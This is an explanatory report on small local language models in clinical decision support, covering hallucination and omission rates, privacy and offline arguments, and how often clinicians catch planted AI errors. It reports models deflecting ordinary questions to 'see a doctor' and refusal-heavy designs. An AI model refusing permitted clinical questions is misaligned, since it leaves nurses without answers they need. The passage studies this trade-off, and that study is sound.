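# Small language models for clinical decision support under human review: when a hallucination trade-off is acceptable

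## Small local models in clinics, and the argument for accepting their errors

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information or suggestions about a particular patient, and the clinician decides what to do. Much of it follows fixed rules, such as alerting the clinician when two prescribed drugs interact. A newer kind uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise records or list possible diagnoses in ordinary prose. The most capable language models run in their suppliers' data centres, so hospitals that use them send their questions over the internet. Some clinics and hospitals would rather run a much smaller model on their own machine and have a clinician read every output.

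Small models make more mistakes than the largest ones. The usual defence of using them is that the clinician will catch the mistakes and that the clinic gains enough to justify the extra care. The strength of this defence depends partly on the mistakes, and at least as much on the clinician reading the output and on what the clinic would do without the model.

### A delivery in Luweero District

Crane AI Labs built an Android application called EaseHealth for health workers in rural Uganda, who often cannot reach a senior doctor, even by phone. It runs a version of MedGemma, a Google model with medical training and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and the usual measure of its size). The application works offline and takes about 40 seconds to produce a structured assessment with warning signs, checks to make and a confidence score. Google's *Offline MedGemma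 deployment for health workers in rural Uganda* describes a midwife who used it on her own initiative during a complicated four-hour delivery. The assessment flagged a risk of eclampsia, in which a woman with dangerously high blood pressure in or around pregnancy has seizures. The midwife made the checks, ruled out eclampsia and continued with her own plan, and the mother delivered safely.

This is one case out of about 87 assessments that health workers recorded in five days of testing at 15 facilities. The model's supplier reported the case and the developer's own clinical partners verified it, so it is not evidence of how often the system errs. It does show what successful review involves. The output was a claim that someone at the bedside could test without the phone, and the midwife had the skill to test it. If eclampsia had been developing and the screen had not mentioned it, she would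 have had no claim to check.

*Human review* means a clinician reads an output, and may correct or reject it, before it affects care. A *hallucination* is a statement in the output that the patient record, the sources or medical knowledge do not support, such as an allergy the patient does not have. An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact or warning that the output should contain but does not, such as the eclampsia warning in the imagined case above.

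EaseHealth is also designed to give no dosage advice. This is a *scope refusal*, in which the system declines a request because the developer has ruled out that class of request in advance. In *abstention*, the system declines because it estimates that its answer to the particular question is likely to be wrong. Either way, the clinician decides without the model's answer.

"Small" has no settled meaning. In *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare*, Garg, Raza and colleagues (2025) found early definitions that ranged from 1 to 20 billion parameters and later ones that compared a model with the largest of its day. They set their own limit at 7 billion because bigger models typically need high-end graphics processors. Here, a *small language model* has roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, a phone or a single workstation. *Local deployment* means that the clinic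 runs the model on its own hardware, so patient data need not leave the clinic. Larger models can also be deployed locally, and much of the argument below depends on that.

### Two trades

A clinic that adopts such a system may be accepting two different trade-offs. The first is more hallucination in return for a model that runs locally. The second is less flexibility, meaning a narrower range of requests that the system will try to answer, in return for a model that refuses what it cannot do safely. Refusals, which people often propose as a remedy for hallucinations, also leave clinicians without answers they need.

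*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, built around a 4-billion-parameter model that first looks up passages in medical guidelines. Ren tested it on 312 primary-care cases written by nurses in Kenya. To isolate the effect of model size, Ren also ran a series of models on the same cases with the guideline search switched off. The 2-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in 26% of cases, the 4-billion-parameter model in 16%, and models of about 30 billion parameters, which need a server, in 6% to 9%. On these figures, using the 4-billion-parameter model on a phone instead of a 30-billion-parameter model on a server would lead to 7 to 10 more harmful answers per hundred.

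The loss of flexibility shows up in Ren's work on the wording of the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Under plain instructions, the 4-billion-parameter model deflected a third of the questions, in effect telling the nurse to see a doctor, and its answers contained only 14% of the facts that experts had listed as essential. Ren then rewrote the instructions to require concrete first steps. Deflections fell to 3% and the share of essential facts doubled to 28%, but potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, or roughly one more for every ten deflections removed. That trade-off may well be worth making when the nurse is the most senior person in the building, because "see a doctor" is then close to no answer.

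The choice of model affected the trade-off more than the instructions did. A second model of the same size was more helpful throughout, but under the same rewritten instructions it gave 11 answers that the grader classed as dangerous if followed. The model Ren chose gave one, which Ren attributed to a grading error after a follow-up check.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The grader was a language model that Ren had compared with physicians only on a different scoring task, and a second language model did the follow-up check on the dangerous answers. Ren says that clinicians have yet to confirm those judgements and that the system has not been tested in the field.

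Some developers give up much more flexibility for safety. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2025) describes a system for patients awaiting surgery in which a classifier sorts each message. The system answers clinical questions with the exact text clinicians wrote beforehand, and the small language model handles only casual conversation. The model therefore has no opportunity to hallucinate a clinical fact, but a patient whose question the clinicians did not anticipate gets no answer tailored to it. Crane AI Labs has published two models that make this trade-off to different degrees. It describes its *v2.1 Instruct MedGemma (SFT-only)* as a conservative version with "perfect refusal compliance", and directs users who want the best overall performance to the other model.

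### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for accepting the errors of a small local model under human review looks like this:

1. The local model brings a benefit that the clinic cannot get in another way.
2. A reader can see the model's errors in its output.
3. Clinicians do catch those errors, including errors in edge cases, the rare or unusual cases that the model's training and tests cover poorly.
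4. Where clinicians would not catch an error, the system can refuse, at a tolerable cost in useful answers.
5. The errors that remain after all this do less harm than the best alternative that the clinic really has.

If all five premises hold, the clinic may reasonably accept a model that is wrong more often, but the argument needs each of them. Without a distinctive benefit, there is no reason to accept any extra errors. Visibility and catching are separate premises because an error can be obvious to anyone who checks, but a hurried clinician may not check. The final comparison has to be with an option the clinic actually has, such as a cloud model under contract, a printed guideline, or a colleague who answers the phone on some days.

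The following sections test premises 2 to 5. Premise 1 comes first because people often treat the reasons for running a model locally as obvious, and several are weaker than they seem.

### Does a local model bring a benefit not otherwise available?

The most common reason for using small local models in clinics is data protection. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) cites concerns about privacy and data sovereignty under HIPAA, the US health-information law, and GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), writing from inside Lausanne University Hospital, report in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* that commercial models process data outside the hospital, and that the hospital lacks the computing power to run large models itself. A small local model seems to solve both problems.

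In the United States, a hospital can meet the legal conditions for sending patient data to a supplier by signing a business associate agreement, in which the supplier accepts duties under HIPAA. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) bars customers from using its services with patient health data unless they have such an agreement. According to OpenAI's help pages, eligible customers who connect their own software to the models can accept a standard agreement online. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists versions of ChatGPT for healthcare organisations and for clinicians among the products that an agreement can cover. OpenAI also reports that hospitals and academic medical centres are already rolling out the healthcare version. Although this is a supplier's report about its own sales, it is enough to refute the claim that privacy law rules cloud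 models out of American hospitals.

A better privacy argument concerns the resources needed for compliance. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, point out that a contract requires legal review, an IT team and a budget for each query, which many organisations cannot supply, and that European law restricts the transfer of health data outside the Union. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) adds institutional review to these requirements. Some modest institutions do get past these obstacles. San Juan Regional Medical Center, a community-owned hospital with a largely rural population in the American Southwest, began using a commercial clinical AI platform in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Clinical AI gains ground in a resource-constrained hospital*. Buying any such platform takes some legal and technical work,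 which a practice with three doctors and no IT staff may be unable to do.

An institution can also choose between local and cloud models case by case. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a mobile application for psychiatric decision support that lets the clinician choose a cloud mode or an on-device mode based on how sensitive the case is. If a clinic has that option, privacy justifies using the weaker on-device model only for cases too sensitive for the cloud.

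Cost is a second reason, but it is easy to overstate. Alkiek and colleagues put the price of a frontier model at $50 per million output tokens, the word fragments that suppliers bill for. At that price, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, costs five cents, and a clinic that asks a hundred such questions a day pays $5 a day plus a charge for input text. A hospital in a rich country would hardly notice that sum, though a rural health centre might not have it. Local models have upfront costs too. EaseHealth runs on phones with 8 GB of memory, and Crane AI Labs found that most health workers' own phones have too little. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a study of answering questions from patient records on a single notebook computer, used a MacBook with 48 GB of memory and acknowledges that under-resourced clinics may not have one.

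The need to work without a connection is a much harder argument to rebut, because no contract helps a midwife whose phone has no signal. Small models can also now run on hardware cheap enough for such places. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), a team at HelpMum Africa measured a median response time of 14.3 seconds from a maternal-health assistant on a 6 GB Android phone with no network. The argument depends, however, on whether the clinic is really offline. Ren, for instance, describes connections in Zanzibar as intermittent and mobile data as costly, which is different from having no connection. A clinic that loses its connection for an hour a week has a much weaker case for a local model than one that never had a connection.

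A local model also gives the clinic control over changes. The supplier of a cloud model can change or withdraw it, and a hospital that tested last year's version has learned little about this year's. Xu and colleagues list the need to control a model's life cycle among the obstacles to using language models in hospitals. A model file on the clinic's own disk stays as it was on the day of testing. Ren applies the same idea to the guidelines, which come with the application as a fixed bundle with a digital fingerprint for each document, so that anyone can later check which text an answer drew on. But a frozen model keeps its faults, and guidelines change, so someone has to deliver corrections. Some offline systems, such as the one in *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026), have no mechanism for updating the model or returning to an earlier version.

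A hospital that accepts all of this and keeps its data and its model in the building still has no reason to choose a *small* model unless it lacks the hardware for a larger one. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, tested models that an institution can host itself. Two of them, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, are designed to run on a single graphics processor, with 16 GB of memory for the first and 80 GB for the second. Each model was given the patient's history and a written description of the imaging findings for 207 published radiology cases, and picked a diagnosis for each case from a list.

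| Model | Where it runs | Correct diagnoses (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | local | 76.3% (70.1–81.6) |
| gpt-oss-20b | local | 80.7% (74.8–85.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | local | 83.1% (77.4–87.6) |
| Gemma 4 31B | local | 86.5% (81.1–90.5) |
| GPT-5.1 | cloud | 89.4% (84.4–92.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | cloud | 91.8% (87.2–94.8) |

Moving from 9 to 31 billion parameters removes about two in five of the wrong diagnoses, and no data leave the hospital. Moving from there to GPT-5.1 gains about three points, well within the margin of error for 207 cases. In Ren's series, answer quality likewise rose steeply up to about 30 billion parameters and then levelled off, and a model of 397 billion did no better.

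Choosing from a list is easier than giving open-ended advice, though, and a larger local model is not necessarily good enough. Xu and colleagues tested six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on real French-language records. The best were nearly perfect at retrieving a single fact from a long text, but clinicians' ratings for decision support ranged from dissatisfied to neutral. Those models belong to older families than the ones in the table, so newer ones may do better, but a hospital would have to test them on its own records to find out.

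Finally, many lists of the advantages of small models, including Garg and colleagues', include speed. Small models are fast when they give a short, direct answer. But one way to make a small model more accurate is to let it write out its reasoning first, and Alkiek and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model took 81 seconds per medical question when it did so, against about 10 when it answered directly. In the Ugandan district where Walusimbi and colleagues work, a clinical officer may have less than five minutes for the whole consultation. A clinic has to choose between the faster answer and the more careful one, and the figures for error rates and waiting times may come from different ways of running the model.

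Premise 1 therefore holds only in some places. It holds for a health post with no dependable connection and no server, where the only alternative to a model on a phone is no model. It holds less firmly for a small practice that has a connection but nobody to negotiate and manage a contract, since the practice might be able to use a standard agreement or a bought-in product. It mostly fails for a hospital with a legal department and a server room. Such a hospital may have good reasons to keep everything in the building, but those are reasons to use the largest model its hardware can hold.

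Small models tend to bring the clearest benefit in places with the fewest people to check them, which creates a difficulty for the rest of the argument. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) recommends a model of 3 billion parameters for rural and low-income settings, including those "where clinician oversight may be limited". That model was the most accurate in the study, and it answered between 49% and 65% of the medical questions correctly. Premise 3 requires users to notice when the model is wrong, but Ren's intended users in Zanzibar are nurses who often lack midwifery training to international standards and would consult the application because they are unsure of the answer.

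## What small models get wrong, and how serious the errors are

A nurse who consults a model because she is unsure of the answer can still catch a mistake if it is visible on the screen. Premise 2 is that such mistakes are visible. That depends on what the model gets wrong, which varies a great deal by task.

### Errors by task and by size

*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* tested eight openly available models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on judging how urgent a patient's case is, choosing which specialists to involve, and naming likely diagnoses. The researchers took 2,083 cases from a research database of emergency visits and gave each model the patient's history, basic details and first vital signs. They tested each model as released and again after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the task. They also ran the same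 test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial cloud model, without fine-tuning it.

In the table, the triage score is the share of patients placed at exactly the right urgency level. The other two scores are roughly the share of a model's suggestions that match a reference list. The figures after fine-tuning come from whichever of three training methods worked best.

| Task | 1B model, before | 1B model, after | Best small model, before | Best small model, after | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
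|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage level | 29.4% | 65.3% | 53.6% | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Specialist referral | 42.4% | 69.7% | 68.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Diagnosis | 38.3% | 53.0% | 61.2% | 68.8% | 74.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the larger small models generally did much better than the smallest. Fine-tuning removed most of that difference in triage, where the 1-billion-parameter model matched models up to eight times its size. In diagnosis, it remained 16 points behind the best small model, which has 7 billion parameters and was still behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. When each model could name three diagnoses, the best small model named no correct one for 26% of patients, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gaps probably remained in diagnosis because there are thousands of possible diagnoses, too many for about 1,250 training cases to cover, while triage has only five possible answers.

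The small models' wins over the commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, deserve less weight than the table suggests. The database had no referral labels, so the researchers had Claude write them from the final diagnoses. Fine-tuning on those labels taught the small models to reproduce Claude's labelling patterns, which may explain why they outscored it. In triage, the three-point lead on about 420 test patients could be due to chance.

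The overall triage score also hides the errors that matter most. Emergency departments in the study used a scale from 1, for patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention, to 5, for those who need nothing beyond an examination. Levels 2 and 3 made up 91% of the cases. A program that put every patient at level 2 would be exactly right 46% of the time. It would score about 91% on the paper's more forgiving measure, which also accepts a level one step too urgent. That is higher than any model in the study, yet the program would miss every patient at level 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed all 33 level 1 patients in the test set, placing 30 at level 2 and three at level 3. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model recognised eight. Thirty-three patients are too few to rank the two models, but both results are poor.

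The gap between easy and hard tasks was even wider at Lausanne University Hospital, where Xu and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning. For the easy task, they added two sentences to discharge letters, one naming a dinosaur Jackson and the other saying Jackson was purple, and asked for the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 99.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much a model finds with how much of what it finds is right. The same model scored 21 when it had to extract the side effects of cancer immunotherapy from 400 discharge letters. The best model on that task, Phi4, scored 35, but its 14 billion parameters put it above the limit for "small" in this report. The dinosaur sentences stand out in a medical letter, but to find a side effect the model has to work out whether, for example, the treatment caused a patient's inflamed bowel.

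At Lausanne, the best language models scored 34 at finding names, dates and other identifying details, while an older type of model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 94. Training on local examples can therefore help more than using a larger general model when a task is narrow and has a fixed set of answers. The same does not hold for open-ended advice, because no clinic can collect training examples for every question a nurse might ask, and harmful-answer rates in Ren's Zanzibar results fell steeply as model size increased.

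### Medically trained models

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared general models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with models given extra medical training, such as Meditron and Med-Alpaca. On a benchmark of medical hallucination, the recent general models typically resisted hallucination well from the start, while older models, including the medical ones, often began with low resistance. Because the medical models were also older, the comparison cannot separate the effect of medical training from that of two years of general progress.

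Xu and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because one of their medical models, Meditron3-Phi4, is Phi4 with further medical training. Four clinicians checked the models' English translations of 20 French discharge letters and found invented content in two of Phi4's and 11 of Meditron3-Phi4's. The researchers blame a fault in the medical training, which had cut the model's outputs to a fraction of the length it could otherwise handle. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the medical one hallucinated in two letters and the general one in one, which is no real difference. However, that medical model answered "John Doe" every time it was asked to find a patient's name.

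These results show that medical training can damage a model's other abilities, and that a clinic cannot treat the word "medical" in a model's name as evidence of fewer errors. They do not show that medical training causes hallucination. Xu and colleagues did not test MedGemma, the newer medical family that EaseHealth uses, and they note that it may behave differently.

### Why there is no single hallucination rate

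Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers counted hallucinations.

One reason is the denominator. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check notes that GPT-4, a large cloud model, had written from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They marked 191 of 12,999 sentences as hallucinations, or 1.47%. That sounds like very few, but a note contained about 29 sentences. If hallucinations fell on sentences at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

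1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

or roughly one note in three. The true share would be lower if the hallucinations clustered in a few bad notes. A clinician signs whole notes, so the rate per note tells her more about how often she will have something to catch.

In the same study, the model made 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note, a ratio of nine to one. The reported percentages make omissions look only a little more than twice as common because they have different denominators. The omission rate, 3.45%, is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences.

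Both percentages also average over 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, so the 1.47% is not the error rate of any particular system a clinic could install. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, which produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another experiment, with the same model and the same number of notes, produced three.

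Researchers also disagree about what counts as unsupported. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model judge notes generated from 100 consultations. When they prompted the model to flag anything the transcript did not state outright, it flagged 35.2% of the content on average. When they prompted it to accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it a database of medical terms and drug names, it flagged 9.1%, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

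Many of the literal judge's objections were plainly mistaken. For example, it rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. A harder case is "alert, in no acute distress", which the more tolerant judge accepted as a standard phrase for a patient with normal findings, though nobody in the consultation had said it. A sound inference from medical knowledge is useful in advice about what might be wrong with a patient, but in a record of what a doctor observed, the same kind of inference can add an observation the doctor never made.

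The paper's sample note shows how easily such an error gets through. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years but never says how much, and the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so if he smoked two packs a day, the correct figure is 30. Vachhani and colleagues work for a clinical documentation software company that has an interest in the tolerant standard, but their experiment shows how much the standard matters.

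Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured the effect of the standard more directly. They examined three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. A language model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then reviewed the 5,898 most important candidates, under instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

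The researchers then took about a fifth of the notes and reviewed the same candidate errors under different standards:

| Reviewing model | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model alone | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a tiebreak | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
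| Stricter model alone | Keep if worth correcting before signing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes with an error was 28% or 97% depending on the reviewer's instruction, although the scribes and their notes were the same in both cases. Changing only the reviewing model doubled the strict figure.

Clinicians' judgments offer only limited evidence about which standard is right. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a mixture of upheld and rejected candidates without saying which were which. The clinicians judged all 13 of the rejected ones to be real errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians may tend to agree with anything already flagged.

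The figures are not comparable even when the source material is similar. Asgari and colleagues took their transcripts from a public collection that Fox and colleagues also used. Of the notes that the scribes wrote from this collection, 43.4% contained at least one error under the strict standard, while the headline figure from Asgari and colleagues is 1.47%. Different systems wrote the notes, but those two numbers don't show which system was safer.

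The right answer to a treatment question can depend on the edition of the guideline. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used an automatic checker to compare a model's answers with four European heart guidelines, then audited by hand all 606 claims that the checker rejected on its first pass. Only 284 contradicted the guideline. The checker was wrong about 235, another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. A local model that isn't updated is likely to produce more of these outdated answers each year.

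### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

A wrong start date for a cough and a false allergy each count as one hallucination. To separate errors by seriousness, Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true when comparing individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a clinic that counted only hallucinations would miss 77% of the major errors.

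Counting omissions as well as hallucinations can reverse the ranking of two systems. In the two best experiments, GPT-4 wrote 25 notes under each of two sets of instructions. The first set produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the second produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first therefore had fewer major hallucinations but 11 major errors in total, compared with two for the second.

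A more useful measure would give each error a weight according to its possible harm and allow for the chance that the reviewer catches it. For each kind and severity of error *s*, let *n* be the number of such errors per hundred outputs, *w* the weight for harm, and *c* the catch rate, meaning the share that the reviewer notices and corrects. The harm that remains after review is then

H = Σₛ nₛ × wₛ × (1 − cₛ)

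This sum reduces to a plain hallucination rate if omissions are ignored, all hallucinations are equally harmful and nobody reviews the output. The formula also shows why a clinic cannot assess a model's error rate without considering how easy the errors are to spot. A model that makes twice as many errors as another can cause less harm if the reader catches nearly all of them.

The weights are a matter of judgement. Asgari and colleagues use five grades, based on medical-device safety practice, that combine the severity of the injury with the number of patients affected. One patient's death is "major" on this scale, and several deaths are "catastrophic". The number of patients matters for software because one fault can recur in every clinic that installs it. Clinicians do not assign such grades very precisely. When a doctor graded 20 missing facts using Fox and colleagues' written three-grade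 scale, 14 matched the existing grades and the other six were one grade off. This agreement is good enough to distinguish a wrong dose from a clumsy phrase, but not to justify a score with decimal places.

Severity figures also depend on how the researchers searched for errors. Fox and colleagues rated 77% of the errors they found critical, while Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinations major. Fox and colleagues' strict review had already discarded most of the trivial errors, so serious ones made up more of what remained. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the scribes were more dangerous.

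Human notes contain errors too, and any weighting has to apply to them as well. Moramarco and colleagues, whom Asgari and colleagues cite, counted an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. GPT-4 looks slightly better, with 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, but the two groups of researchers used different standards. A comparison by Palm and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, applied one standard to AI and doctors' notes for the same encounters and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. The company that made the AI product ran the comparison.

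### Which errors a reader can see

People often imagine a hallucination as something bizarre, such as a drug that does not exist or an invented study. The heart-guideline audit by Masimov and colleagues found few errors like that. GPT-5.4, a large cloud model, had answered 160 questions from memory, without seeing the guidelines. After the researchers grouped repeats of the same error and a practising internist confirmed the results, 59 distinct hallucinations remained:

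- 25 gave a wrong number for a threshold, dose or cut-off.
- 14 changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended".
- Eight gave the wrong official grade for a recommendation or for the evidence behind it.
- Six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients.
- Six cited part of a guideline for something it does not contain.

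All but the last six errors are distortions of something real. The automatic checker had caught all of these errors, so they might not be representative of errors in general. To find out what it had missed, the internist judged 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong, and all five were near misses of the same sort. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The wrong number looks plausible, and a doctor who half remembers the guideline may well find it reassuring.

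Small models may make a different mix of errors from large ones. Some of their mistakes are crude, such as naming every patient on a ward "John Doe", and any reader would reject them. If a larger share of a small model's errors were that obvious, its higher error rate would matter less. But none of these studies sorts a small model's errors by how easy they are to spot, and a small model that makes crude errors can also make subtle ones.

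Whether a reader can spot an error depends on what she can compare the output with, and some errors contradict information she already has. One scribe in the study by Fox and colleagues listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, for a patient who takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. Another recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had stated. Anyone who checks the note against the transcript can find these errors without special knowledge. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, which the doctor who took the call would know she hadn't done.

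Even these errors become harder to see once the source is gone. A specialist who reads the note a month later has no reason to doubt the examination it describes. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe entered an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so the false entry could lead someone to withhold it. Neither the transcript nor the recording could show what the patient had said, so somebody would have to remember the answer or ask the patient again.

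Other errors, such as the heart-rate threshold, are consistent with the patient's record and conflict only with medical knowledge. The chart can show that a patient's heart reached 172 beats per minute, but not whether 172 should count as abnormal. The reader has to know the guideline or look it up to see the error, so how visible it is depends partly on the reader. A heart specialist may spot a wrong threshold that a general practitioner, or a nurse who asked because she was unsure, would accept.

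Omissions are hard for a reader to catch because there is no statement to question. One scribe repeatedly dropped the diagnosis that the doctor had just explained to the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. The resulting notes contained nothing false. To notice the gap, a reader has to work out what the note should contain and compare that with the output, which is much of the work the software was meant to save. Even with the complete transcript, Fox and colleagues' reviewing models upheld only 6% of suspected omissions, compared with 32% of suspected errors in doses or measurements. This is partly because whether a missing detail belonged in the note is more open to argument than whether a dose is correct.

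The retrieval test at Lausanne shows that omissions occur even in tasks that small models do well. Five of the six models never gave a wrong colour for the dinosaur, and any errors they made were failures to find it. Phi4 missed the planted sentences in about 13% of the letters that contained them. If the question had been whether a long record mentioned a previous reaction to an anaesthetic, the same error would be to answer no, and a doctor who had not read the record would have no reason to doubt that answer. A wrong triage level is similarly hard to spot. A "2" beside a patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment contains no false detail to catch, so the nurse can find the error only by doing the triage herself.

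Premise 2 therefore holds for only some outputs. It holds best when the output makes a specific claim about a source that is short, open beside the output and familiar to the reader. It is weakest for diagnosis and treatment advice, where small models also tend to make the most errors. A clinic can help reviewers by requiring the system to show the guideline passage behind each recommendation, as Ren's assistant can. Reviewers who see "170" in the passage and "175" in the advice can spot the error without remembering the guideline. But this works only if the system has found the right passage, and it doesn't help them notice a warning that the model left out.

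## How often clinicians catch errors in AI output

A clinician with the guideline passage open beside the model's advice will spot a wrong number only if she compares the two. The first half of premise 3 is that clinicians make such comparisons and correct the errors they find. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in AI output, giving it to clinicians and counting how many errors they leave uncorrected.

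The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer corrects an error in the output. It is hard to measure in ordinary use because a hospital can count the errors its doctors corrected, but not the ones every reader missed. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem, but they take place outside real care.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

Many American patients can write to their doctor through a website, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with these inboxes, often by drafting the reply. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which appeared in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*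 describe the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
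- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. The average doctor caught about one third of the four faulty drafts, and one doctor corrected all four. Five doctors caught the error in the ketoacidosis case, although the child had textbook signs of the condition. With so few doctors, that result is compatible with a true catch rate from 11% to 47%, but even at 47% most doctors would send the reply with the error in it.

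The same experiment shows why accuracy and edit counts are poor substitutes for the catch rate. A doctor who sent all 18 drafts without reading them would have been right about 14, an accuracy of 78%, but would have caught no errors. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. Hospital reports of how often staff change AI drafts are therefore weak evidence of how often they catch errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilot projects in which clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them, but an edit can be as minor as softening the greeting or shortening the last paragraph.

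The doctors' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught the errors. After the task, 90% called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate, although only one of the 20 doctors had caught every error.

A catch rate can also mislead if it is reported without how often the reviewer flags correct text. A doctor who rewrote every draft from scratch would probably remove all the errors, but the AI would have saved her no work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which two physicians judged whether each of a set of clinical texts contained an error. One was right about 81% of the texts and the other about 69%. If half the texts had contained an error, a physician could have scored 69% by catching every error and wrongly flagging 62% of the correct texts, or by catching only 38% of the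 errors and wrongly flagging none.

In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the plain factual errors, as Fox and colleagues note. This is surprising, because one would expect doctors to miss omissions more often than false statements. But there were only four errors in all, and the missing warnings were easier to notice than many omissions because the patient's message described the symptoms that called for them. Someone reading a two-page note about a long consultation has no such prompt.

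### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study had to do something with each draft, but those in a trial in Pakistan could ignore the AI altogether. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 to look for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their answers critically.

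*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study in which each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available alongside the usual reference works. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

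| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

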